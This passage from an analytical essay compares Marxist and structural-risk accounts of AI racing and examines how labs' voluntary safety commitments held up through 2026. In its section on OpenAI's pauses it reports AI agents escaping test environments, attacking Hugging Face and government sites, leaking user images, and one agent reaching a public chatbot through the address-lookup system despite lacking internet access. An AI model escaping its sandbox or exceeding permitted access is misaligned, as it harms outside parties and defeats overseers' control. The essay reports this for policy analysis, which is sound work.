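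### When companies no longer need people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch focuses more on why people are so hard to stop than on what they give up. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it does not matter who is in front.

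Critch's main example is a story about a "production web":

1. Companies start to use AI that can manage staff and make business decisions.
2. Companies that automate less fall behind, so the others automate more.
3. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, until together they can build and run everything they need without people.
4. They go on expanding and use up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen.

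He then changes the details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves rather than lose the companies' business. Every version ends the same way, because competition removes whatever is slower.

It is not obvious why companies would do this if their AI systems obeyed the shareholders, since shareholders need oxygen too. Critch has answered that boards would tell their automated managers to stop checking with them, because a company that waits for its board loses business to one that does not. This explains how shareholders might lose control of their company for a while, but it explains less well why they would never take it back, even when their lives depended on it.

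Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning from companies to governments and culture. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work.
3. AI takes over the work, since firms and states that insist on using humans fall behind.
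4. Economies and governments then have less reason to serve people, and AI pursues any harmful goals they already reward more effectively.
5. The damage spreads, for example when companies use their new wealth to change the law.
6. Eventually people can no longer influence what happens to them, and may be unable to meet their basic needs.

They give the example of coffee, which farmers, shippers and baristas supply to people who can pay. Most people can pay because someone wants their labour. For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to labour. If AI did the work, that money would go elsewhere, and markets would begin to produce for whoever received it. For governments, the closest existing case is an oil state, which depends less on taxing its citizens and can therefore ignore them more easily.

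*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress, and considers their forecasts rather unlikely. The advances of 2026 make continued progress a safer assumption than before. The third step remains the most doubtful, because a firm can give much of its work to AI while people still control the firm's budget and aims. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put firms that keep such oversight at a disadvantage, but how much the oversight would cost them is an empirical question.

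Their argument is also mainly about a later stage than the race between labs, when firms and governments use AI. These users would face this pressure even if only one lab sold it.

### Four points of comparison

| | Source of the pressure | Importance of ownership | Who gains | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marxists | Rivalry among capitals that must make a profit | Central | Owners of the successful firms | An end to production for profit, though some also see value in common rules |
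| Dafoe | Economic and military competition | Matters if it makes a group more competitive | Groups that adopt a technology early | Shared norms and institutions |
| Scott Alexander | Any competition in which people can trade away something they value | Minor | Nobody for long | A coordinator strong enough to enforce agreements |
| Critch | Pressure to produce more and faster | Minor | Automated companies, and at first their customers | Less competitive pressure and more cooperation |
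| Kulveit and colleagues | Pressure on firms, states and culture to replace people | Owners can lose power too | Early adopters, at first | No known plan, only partial measures |

The two accounts have more in common than the first column suggests. Brenner and Wood allowed that people competed before capitalism, but denied that they had to do so by cutting costs. On their view, property relations determine what behaviour competition rewards. Dafoe's theory explains why groups adopt whatever gives them an advantage, but explaining why lower costs became such an advantage requires something like the Marxists' history.

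Marxists, in turn, need something like Dafoe's theory to explain how states behave. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad point out that countries rely overwhelmingly on technology from abroad. They argue that leaders do more to speed its adoption when competition between states makes them fear attack or coercion. If this is right, the pressure on governments to adopt technology varies with world politics, and profit alone cannot explain it.

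The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* depends more on ownership than its language suggests. The coffee drinker in the example depends on wages because most people own little that pays an income. If everyone owned an equal share of the data centres, they could still buy coffee after wages disappeared. Kulveit and colleagues consider income from capital but doubt that it would preserve people's power. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats, despite their great wealth, lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. A Marxist could use the same example, since the entrepreneurs were also owners, though of a different kind of property.

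The accounts also disagree about whether the race is a mistake that everyone would like to correct. In Scott Alexander's traps, nearly everyone would accept a way out. In the Marxist account, the owners of successful firms and the suppliers of chips profit from the race and will defend it. Nvidia's lobbying to sell chips in China fits the Marxist view better. The distinction is not absolute, because Kulveit and colleagues also describe companies that lobby against the public interest, with the tobacco industry as their example. They also cite work by Dominic Leggett that blames corporate capitalism specifically, on the grounds that a corporation has many of a person's legal rights but no conscience.

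These differences affect what people should do. Critch believes that persuading a whole group of walkers to change direction can be easier than persuading one to leave the group, which is an argument for common rules over pressure on single companies. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the concept, explains it through market structure and roles such as producer and consumer. Posting as tkgilbert, he asks whether an industry has monopolies, unions and regulators that companies have captured. His use of roles is close to Marx's treatment of capitalists as personifications of economic categories.

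But Gilbert suggests that AI companies might warrant new kinds of antitrust enforcement, which usually preserves or increases the number of competitors. In race models, more competitors usually mean a faster race. A government that wanted to slow AI down would have to prevent the monopoly Gilbert fears, reduce competition as Critch wishes, or regulate a monopoly closely enough to avoid both problems.

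### Labs without private shareholders

A frontier lab owned equally by its 2,000 employees could have no outside investors but still sell to the same customers as a private rival and rent chips from the same suppliers. Marxists who follow Brenner predict that such a lab would race, because it would depend on the market. Rosa Luxemburg made a similar argument at the turn of the twentieth century, when she wrote that members of workers' cooperatives have to drive themselves as hard as a capitalist would, or the business fails. Dafoe's theory also predicts that the lab would have to keep up or lose resources, and Critch would add that if it dropped out, another company would take its place.

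Employee ownership could still change the lab's priorities. Employees who plan to leave in three years may prefer higher pay now to a model that earns money in five. They might also worry more than investors about being replaced. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests this worry would not save their jobs, since a lab that kept human researchers while a rival automated would fall behind. The 2,000 could end up owning a lab where none of them works. Scott Alexander would expect this to happen more slowly if the lab had large cash reserves, because spare resources let a competitor keep its values for longer.

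Suppose a government owns the lab, funds it through taxes and does not need it to sell anything. If the private rival is in the same country, Brenner's followers would expect a slower pace. Dafoe would too, because a government has little reason to fear conquest by a company that its own police can close. Critch's concept suggests that the private labs would carry on regardless. Kulveit and colleagues identify a motive that does not require a rival. A government can use AI in place of human officials, who may build up power of their own or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. A state lab might therefore keep working quickly to strengthen the government's control over its own staff and citizens.

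Dafoe predicts a race if a state-owned lab has a foreign rival backed by another state. The followers of Cliff also predict a race. They differ from Dafoe only in that they would call the lab a capital, because it has to match a foreign competitor.

Dafoe would still expect two states without private capital to race if they feared each other, while a Marxist who considers capitalism necessary for the race would not. The nuclear programmes of the Soviet Union and Mao's China support Dafoe's view, unless both countries were capitalist, as Cliff's school holds.

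### Whether competition is natural

Marxists object that describing competition without mentioning property relations makes a historical arrangement look natural. Friedrich Engels made this objection in 1875 to writers who applied Darwin to society. He argued that they had first projected the competition of English capitalism onto nature, then used nature as proof that human society must always work that way. Marxists can make the same objection to the example of the rats on the island. The rats have no common land, no customs about who may eat what and no way to share a harvest, so they can only struggle for food.

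Treating competition as a fact of nature narrows the choice of remedies. The obvious one is a power strong enough to suppress it, such as a monarch, a world government or Scott Alexander's benevolent machine. But rulers also have rivals, since a monarch depends on generals and officials who could support someone else. Marxists can instead suggest making people and organisations less dependent on winning, for example by guaranteeing a lab public funding so that it could survive coming second.

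Structural-risk writers can answer that arms races are much older than capitalism. Hellenistic kings competed to build larger galleys, and farming peoples displaced many hunter-gatherers thousands of years before wage labor existed. A theory limited to capital does not explain these cases. It could also be dangerous, because people who expect the race to end with capitalism may neglect the inspections and treaties that two socialist countries would still need if they distrusted each other.

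The answer is convincing about states, but structural-risk writers still have to explain when competition, which is almost everywhere, leads to a dangerous race. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition does not always reduce safety. Legal liability, coordination and customers' demand for reliable products can all change the result, so the effect has to be established in each setting. Airlines, for instance, compete hard, yet flying has become very safe under strict common rules. Brenner's followers have a partial explanation, at least for firms, which is that the pressure is strongest where an organisation must sell to survive. Dafoe's explanation, that a rival must be close enough to matter, also covers states but is less exact about what the rival threatens.

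### Evidence that fits every account

Experiments with volunteers can show whether a competitive situation affects people's choices, but not what kind of society produces such situations. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development in a simple game respond mainly to the level of danger, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. As the title indicates, falling behind pushed players toward unsafe choices. This supports any account that blames the situation over individual character. Dafoe could point out that the players owned no capital. A Marxist could reply that the game's rules rewarded individual players for speed, and that property and markets do the same in the real industry.

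Reports on the industry have the same limitation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first, companies have too little reason to prevent harm that falls mostly on other people, and governments increasingly treat AI as strategically important. All the accounts predict these findings, and they also predict that labs will answer a rival's release with their own, that work will continue after a researcher resigns in protest, and that executives will ask for limits that bind their competitors too.

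More observations of this sort will not settle the dispute, because the leading labs are too alike. Nearly all are private companies that need customers or investors, and the most important ones are in two countries that fear each other. So nobody can observe what happens when market dependence, private ownership or military rivalry is missing. A publicly funded lab that sold nothing and still built some of the world's most capable models would provide a comparison, especially if it were in a country without a powerful enemy, but no such lab exists.

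## What happens to voluntary safety commitments

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have made many public safety promises that no law enforced. A company that keeps such a promise could lose customers, investors and its place among the most advanced labs. If a lab suffers for falling behind its competitors, it should find some promises much easier to keep than others.

### What the theory predicts

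Imagine a lab that makes two promises. It will publish a safety report on each new model, which takes ten people a month to write. It will also stop training if a model proves too dangerous, which could give a rival a six-month lead. On the Marxist account, the lab can afford the report whatever its rivals do, but it can afford to stop only if they stop too. A Marxist should therefore expect three things:

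1. Promises that cost little will last.
2. A company will make a promise that would slow it down conditional on its rivals' behaviour, or drop it.
3. Companies will prefer to promise a process, such as an audit, over a limit on speed.

It would count against the theory if several labs voluntarily signed a limit on how fast they develop AI, or if one lab paused for a long time while its rivals carried on. The prediction that labs won't voluntarily sign such a limit is a weak test of the theory, because almost any theory of self-interest makes it.

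### The White House commitments of 2023

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies would:

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts
- share information about risks with each other, governments and researchers
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
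- help outsiders to find and report security flaws
- develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI made a piece of content
- report publicly what their models can and cannot do
- study risks to society, such as bias
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

None of these limits how fast a company may develop AI. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

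*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. It scores the 16 companies on evidence they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

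The low score for protecting weights, 17%, may reflect secrecy as much as neglect, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. Some of the signatories also hardly develop models. The score seems to fit the theory, since good security is expensive, but a frontier lab's weights are among its most valuable property, so even a lab that cared only about profit would guard them.

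The ranking of companies fits poorly with a simple version of the theory. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which include the companies that compete hardest to build the best models. If competition weakened every kind of promise, those companies should have scored lower than Adobe or Salesforce. A Marxist can answer that most of these promises were easy for a rich company with a large safety staff to keep. That is reasonable, but it means the scores are little evidence of what happens when a promise is hard to keep.

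The scores also cannot show that the promises changed anything. OpenAI, for example, was already paying outside experts to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, partly to show what they did differently as a result.

OpenAI made a more expensive promise that same July. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that Leike's team never received anything close to that amount before OpenAI disbanded it. The theory predicts this outcome. The promise was also easy to break, because nobody outside the company could see how it divided its computing power.

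### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries, including China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that defined thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds.

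That last promise could stop a company completely, but it is weaker evidence against the third prediction than it appears, because each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. A company could therefore sign without knowing how much the promise would restrict it, and could later limit the restriction by setting the thresholds high.

By March 2025 METR had counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks, although xAI's was still a draft. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The theory predicts this kind of condition.

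A company in a hurry can break even a promise that takes little effort to keep. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the safety report weeks later. Sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The report took little effort to write, but waiting for it would have delayed the release, so how hard a promise is to keep depends partly on when it is due.

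### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and required stronger protections at each level. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its protections allowed, and to wait until the protections caught up. It made this promise without waiting for other companies to do the same, which the theory would not predict.

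The second version, of October 2024, kept the pause but added in a note that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered them, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

The policy began to burden Anthropic in May 2025. The company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make biological weapons, so it applied the stricter protections of the third level before it knew whether they were necessary. Anthropic thus kept its promise, but about a week before the release it had made the promise easier to keep by narrowing the level's security requirement, which no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders.

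In February 2026 the third version dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause even if others did not. Anthropic separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and promised regular reports on risk and a public list of safety goals. It would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

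Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not have helped anyone by stopping alone. The company also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals, saying that its tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold and that the government had done little to regulate AI.

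This history matches the theory closely. Over two and a half years, Anthropic added a condition about rivals to its promise about speed, then replaced that promise with promises about reports and goals. But Anthropic justified the change by questioning whether a pause would make people safer, and a charity with no investors might ask the same question. A Marxist has to add that Anthropic's competitive position made this argument attractive, which can't be proved from the policy itself.

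### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for models that could help cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches the more dangerous "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

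The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

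Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. An invented example shows the problem. Suppose three labs' safeguards score 8, 7 and 3 out of 10, and the first two labs have a clause like OpenAI's. When the third lab releases its model, the clause lets each of the others drop to 4 if this adds little to the overall risk. They must stay above the third lab, but its score roughly determines how far they can drop. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as the rival's model becomes more dangerous, because any added risk then looks small by comparison.

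OpenAI wrote the third condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", and it does limit how far the company can go. But the clause is still clear evidence for the second prediction, because in it OpenAI said in advance that a rival's behaviour might make OpenAI's own promise too hard to keep.

In the same revision, OpenAI stopped requiring tests for persuasion under the framework, a change that competition explains less well. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. Testing for persuasion costs little compared with training a model, so under the first prediction OpenAI should have kept it. A sceptic could reply that chatbots were already persuasive, and that a strict threshold might soon have blocked a release. But OpenAI may instead have changed its mind about which dangers mattered most.

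### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, the heads of several AI companies met President Trump at the White House after a summer in which their models had repeatedly broken into other organisations' systems. Trump and six executives signed a short document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta and Musk for xAI. The other two were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

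The accord asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems without permission.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
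3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to Mascellino, the accord creates no new legal requirements, though it acknowledges that turning these steps into law might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

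The accord has no penalties, does not limit how fast a company may develop AI, and never requires a company to stop. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings secret. The accord is weaker on public disclosure than the 2023 commitments, in which companies promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly.

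Public companies in the United States have internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee their accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, executives who knowingly certify false reports can go to prison. The AI companies have agreed to much the same structure for safety, but without criminal penalties for false reports.

Basu recounts that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems. A lack of internal warnings may therefore not have been the main problem. The fourth layer might help, because a board committee can overrule executives. But the accord gives no one outside the company any power to act if the committee does nothing.

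In Gan's model, where the accord does not slow the race, more productive safety research leads the labs to go faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Audits that improved safety research would therefore still reduce risk, but by less than if the labs did not speed up.

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks declared that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei had called for a slower pace seventeen days earlier, but the accord he signed did not include one. The accord is about as clear a case of the third prediction as one could expect, although the companies did not write it alone. The president who hosted them opposed a slowdown, so it is hard to know what they would have signed under a different government.

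### Restraint that cost something

OpenAI's conduct that summer is the best evidence against the theory. In July thousands of its AI agents got out of the closed environment where it was testing them, and hundreds took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. The new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

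OpenAI also acted on its framework. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model, Astra. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It did not use the clause on rivals. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, the first to do so.

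OpenAI released Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so the release did not necessarily break the promise, though OpenAI itself decided what was adequate.

The new controls soon failed. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through the system that translates web addresses into numeric ones. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again. The company expected to have to "hit pause" in future too, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

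OpenAI stopped its frontier research, the work the theory suggests it would protect above all. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI again pauses training of frontier models"), a 2026 article in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reports that ChatGPT and the company's paid service for developers carried on as usual. OpenAI also decided to abandon the affected training run and start a new one. The article also reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training after its own models had escaped from test environments.

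Investors did not seem alarmed. Basu notes that four days after OpenAI announced its second pause, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. That was about 64% above its mid-year valuation. The first pause had not stopped Astra from overtaking Anthropic's models on OpenRouter. Pauses of a few weeks thus appear to hurt a leading lab much less than the theory suggests, though they are weak evidence about the effects of a year-long pause.

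A Marxist can reply that these pauses protected OpenAI itself. According to Kahn, its agents had affected government websites in the United States and Australia and had leaked private images from ChatGPT users. Any company in that position would worry about lawsuits and lost customers. This reply is plausible, but if Marxists explain every pause by self-interest and every failure to pause by competition, no evidence could count against their theory. They would make a more convincing case by predicting how much damage a lab must expect before it stops.

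In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding security flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations that could use it to repair software. This decision is harder to explain as protection against Anthropic's own accidents. Delaying a release like this means losing sales, though Anthropic also gained a reputation for having the most powerful model.

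In the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The government told its agencies to stop using Claude and declared the company a risk to its supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic had kept a promise and lost business to a rival, as the theory predicts. Yet Claude's app soon reached the top of Apple's American download chart, so the refusal also won customers.

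### The race to the top

Anthropic hopes that competition can improve safety in this way more generally. Amodei's "race to the top" works in four steps:

1. A lab adopts a safety practice that its rivals lack.
2. The practice attracts staff, customers or the goodwill of regulators.
3. Rivals copy it so as not to lose them.
4. The first lab no longer has an advantage and looks for another practice.

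The steps are the same as in Marx's workshop, except that a safety practice gives a lab an advantage only if people outside the lab can see it and care enough to change where they work or what they buy. A cheaper production method raises profits even if no one else knows about it.

Some practices have spread as Amodei hoped. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with a framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for which risks to track. In a later document, OpenAI traces part of its approach to the original proposal for responsible scaling policies by METR, a small evaluation group.

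Outside evaluation is also spreading. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government test new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four organisations began assessing the company from the inside in November. One of the four, METR, had just examined Anthropic's internal data.

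Some of these practices are now law, which may be the most durable result. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explained how its existing practices matched new requirements in California and the European Union. Legislators could write such rules more easily because several companies already followed similar practices. Once the law requires a practice, a lab can no longer save money by dropping it, so the practice's survival isn't evidence of whether voluntary promises last.

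The safety commitments that have spread between labs are nearly all processes, such as tests, reports and visits from evaluators. Terms that weaken the commitments have also spread. In October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards to match a rival, and within six months Google and OpenAI both had conditions about other developers. They may have copied Anthropic or arrived at the idea separately. The race to the top has raised the standard of testing and disclosure, but it has not yet produced a promise to slow down that a lab will keep whatever its rivals do.

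### Other reasons for weak promises

This record may have explanations other than competition. Companies may have changed their views of the danger, the promises may have been too vague, or the companies may have feared antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements between competitors.

A change of view explains OpenAI's decision on persuasion quite well. It explains Anthropic's pause poorly if it means that the company came to see AI as less dangerous, because its leaders' warnings grew stronger in 2026. But Anthropic did change its mind about whether its tests could reliably identify dangerous models and about whether stopping alone would do any good, though only the second question depends on rivals.

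Wang and colleagues found that the 2023 commitments often left it unclear what a company had to do. A promise to "empower" safety teams, for example, is almost impossible to break. OpenAI's rule about Critical models was more exact, and it led the company to slow down in August. But Anthropic's promise to pause was also fairly exact. Precise wording seems to make a company either keep a promise or withdraw it in public, rather than quietly ignore it. A Marxist would add that companies help choose the wording and may prefer it vague.

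Antitrust law could explain why labs have not signed an agreement on speed. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to release no new models for six months, a court might see two competitors restricting output, like steel companies agreeing to produce less steel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists a joint pause, shared testing and reports of accidents among useful forms of cooperation. Felstead warns that fear of a lawsuit may deter labs from cooperating, even if the fear is unfounded. Anthropic asked the government in 2024 to clarify what the law allows.

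The labs already cooperate on less sensitive matters. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and OpenAI works with other labs on cyber threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Gan notes that the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, but that US guidance weighs the benefits and harms of joint research and standards instead of forbidding them outright. An agreement on speed would carry more antitrust risk. Labs therefore have a legal reason to prefer joint promises about process, a preference that the third prediction attributes to competition.

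Fear of antitrust law cannot explain why a lab weakens a promise it made alone, because a single company may slow down whenever it likes. It cannot explain the missing 20% of OpenAI's computing power either. Marxists could also argue that antitrust law is one way governments keep competition going. In March 2026 a White House official, Ryan Baasch, called it "a blessing" that the labs' models kept overtaking one another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). But he was arguing that enforcers should be wary of intervening in AI, which suggests the legal danger was smaller than the labs feared.

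The table sets the main events against the four explanations.

| | Competition | Changed views | Vague drafting | Antitrust law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | Explains it | Explains part of it | Does not explain it | Does not explain it |
| OpenAI and Google add conditions about rivals | Explains it | Does not explain it | Does not explain it | Does not explain it |
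| OpenAI drops persuasion from its framework | Explains it only if a threshold was close | Explains it | Does not explain it | Does not explain it |
| The accord has no limit on speed | Explains it | Does not explain it | Does not explain it | Explains it |
| OpenAI twice pauses its own training | Explains it only if the danger threatened its business | Explains it | Does not explain it | Does not explain it |

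Competition accounts for more of these events than any other explanation, and the conditions about rivals are the strongest evidence for it. They are weaker evidence for Marx's version, because other explanations also predict them. In a race model, a lab would attach the same conditions because it wants the prize, and Dafoe would expect them from any group that fears losing resources to a rival. Even a lab run purely for the public good might write such a clause if it believed a careless rival would otherwise win.

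The Marxist version would gain more support if labs' promises changed with their finances, for example if a company weakened its commitments shortly before raising money and strengthened them once it had plenty. Anthropic's record does not show this clearly. It dropped its promise to pause the month it raised $30 billion, but it also quarrelled with the Pentagon that month, and it delayed training for security reasons while preparing to go public.

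## Pauses and binding limits

Marx described one competitive race that a government managed to limit. In chapter 10 of *Capital*, British manufacturers make their workers, many of them children, work as many hours as they can. Marx argued that this depended little on whether an owner was kind or cruel, and that owners would ignore workers' health until society forced them to do otherwise. Parliament eventually forced them to through the Factory Acts, a series of laws on working hours. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies asked for legal limits on their own industry, and left-wing writers disagree about whether to trust these executives.

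### The potters' petition

A hypothetical example shows why one employer could not close earlier alone. A pottery earns £1 for every hour it is open, after paying for wages, clay and fuel, and owes £10 a day in rent and interest. A 12-hour day therefore leaves a profit of £2. If the owner alone switches to ten hours, the profit disappears, because one pottery's shorter day barely changes the price of plates. If a common limit makes every pottery close after ten hours, fewer plates reach the shops and the price rises. If that raises hourly earnings to £1.20, each owner makes £2 again. But if foreign potters supplied the missing plates, the price would not rise and the owners would lose their profit.

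The Staffordshire potteries employed children such as William Wood, who started before he was eight and worked from six in the morning until about nine at night. Twenty-six firms with large potteries there, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law in 1863. They deplored the evils of child labour but wrote that they could not prevent them by "any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers". Marx quotes the petition in a footnote as proof that competition binds even owners who would like to stop. Parliament extended the factory laws to the potteries in 1864.

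In a later edition he added a case where manufacturers did try an agreement. Cotton had become expensive, and the mill owners of Blackburn agreed to work shorter hours until November 1871. The richer ones, who both spun and wove, used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small owners then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money to support the campaign.

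*Capital* also contains a counter-example. In April 1844 Robert Gardner cut the day at his two Preston mills from 12 hours to 11 without waiting for anyone else. After about a year, he was getting the same output at the same cost, and his workers were earning as much as before, because they worked harder during the shorter day. So an employer could sometimes go first without losing money, at least when cutting the day by an hour. The potters may have overestimated how much they would lose by acting alone, and AI labs may be doing the same today.

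### How the limit came to bind

Parliament passed five laws on factory labour between 1802 and 1833 but, as Marx notes, voted no money for officials to enforce them. The Act of 1833 created inspectors. Workers campaigned for years for a ten-hour day, and by the 1840s many also belonged to the Chartist movement for the vote. They found allies among landowners, who were angry with the manufacturers over the repeal of tariffs on imported grain. In 1847 Parliament limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day. Many men's hours fell too, because the mills could not run without the women and young people.

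Employers resisted, some by moving workers on and off shift in relays throughout a 15-hour day so that an inspector could not tell how long anyone had worked. A Stockport cotton spinner named Eskrigge proposed such a scheme, but the inspector refused it. A few months later another spinner was tried for using the same scheme. Three of the four magistrates were cotton spinners, with Eskrigge at their head, and they acquitted the defendant.

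In 1850 Parliament settled the matter with a compromise. It raised the weekday limit to ten and a half hours but required women and young people to work within the same 12-hour period, with an hour and a half for meals. This made the law much easier to enforce, because an inspector who found any of them still at a machine after closing time had evidence of an offence.

The Factory Acts limited one way of competing but left the drive to accumulate intact, so owners competed in other ways, running their machines faster and buying better ones. In the potteries, the law encouraged new drying stoves that used less fuel. Manufacturers had predicted higher costs, but Marx reports that costs did not rise and that pottery exports in 1865 were almost £140,000 above the average of the previous three years.

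### The labs ask for a law

The staff of the AI labs made their first joint request, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on July 28, 2026. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that 1,134 people had signed by the day of publication. The signatories wrote that industry and government might need "the option to buy time", and that the world lacked the tools to slow the whole frontier at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

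The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, concluded that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, and Axios reports that OpenAI helped to shape the wording, so these were not ordinary employees confronting their employers. The letter resembles the potters' petition much more than the ten-hours movement, though the potters asked for a law.

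In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Labs would admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He had not supported a pause in 2023, he explained, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, which makes extra time worth having.

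By November 30 he wanted legislation. In the second essay, Amodei named five principles:

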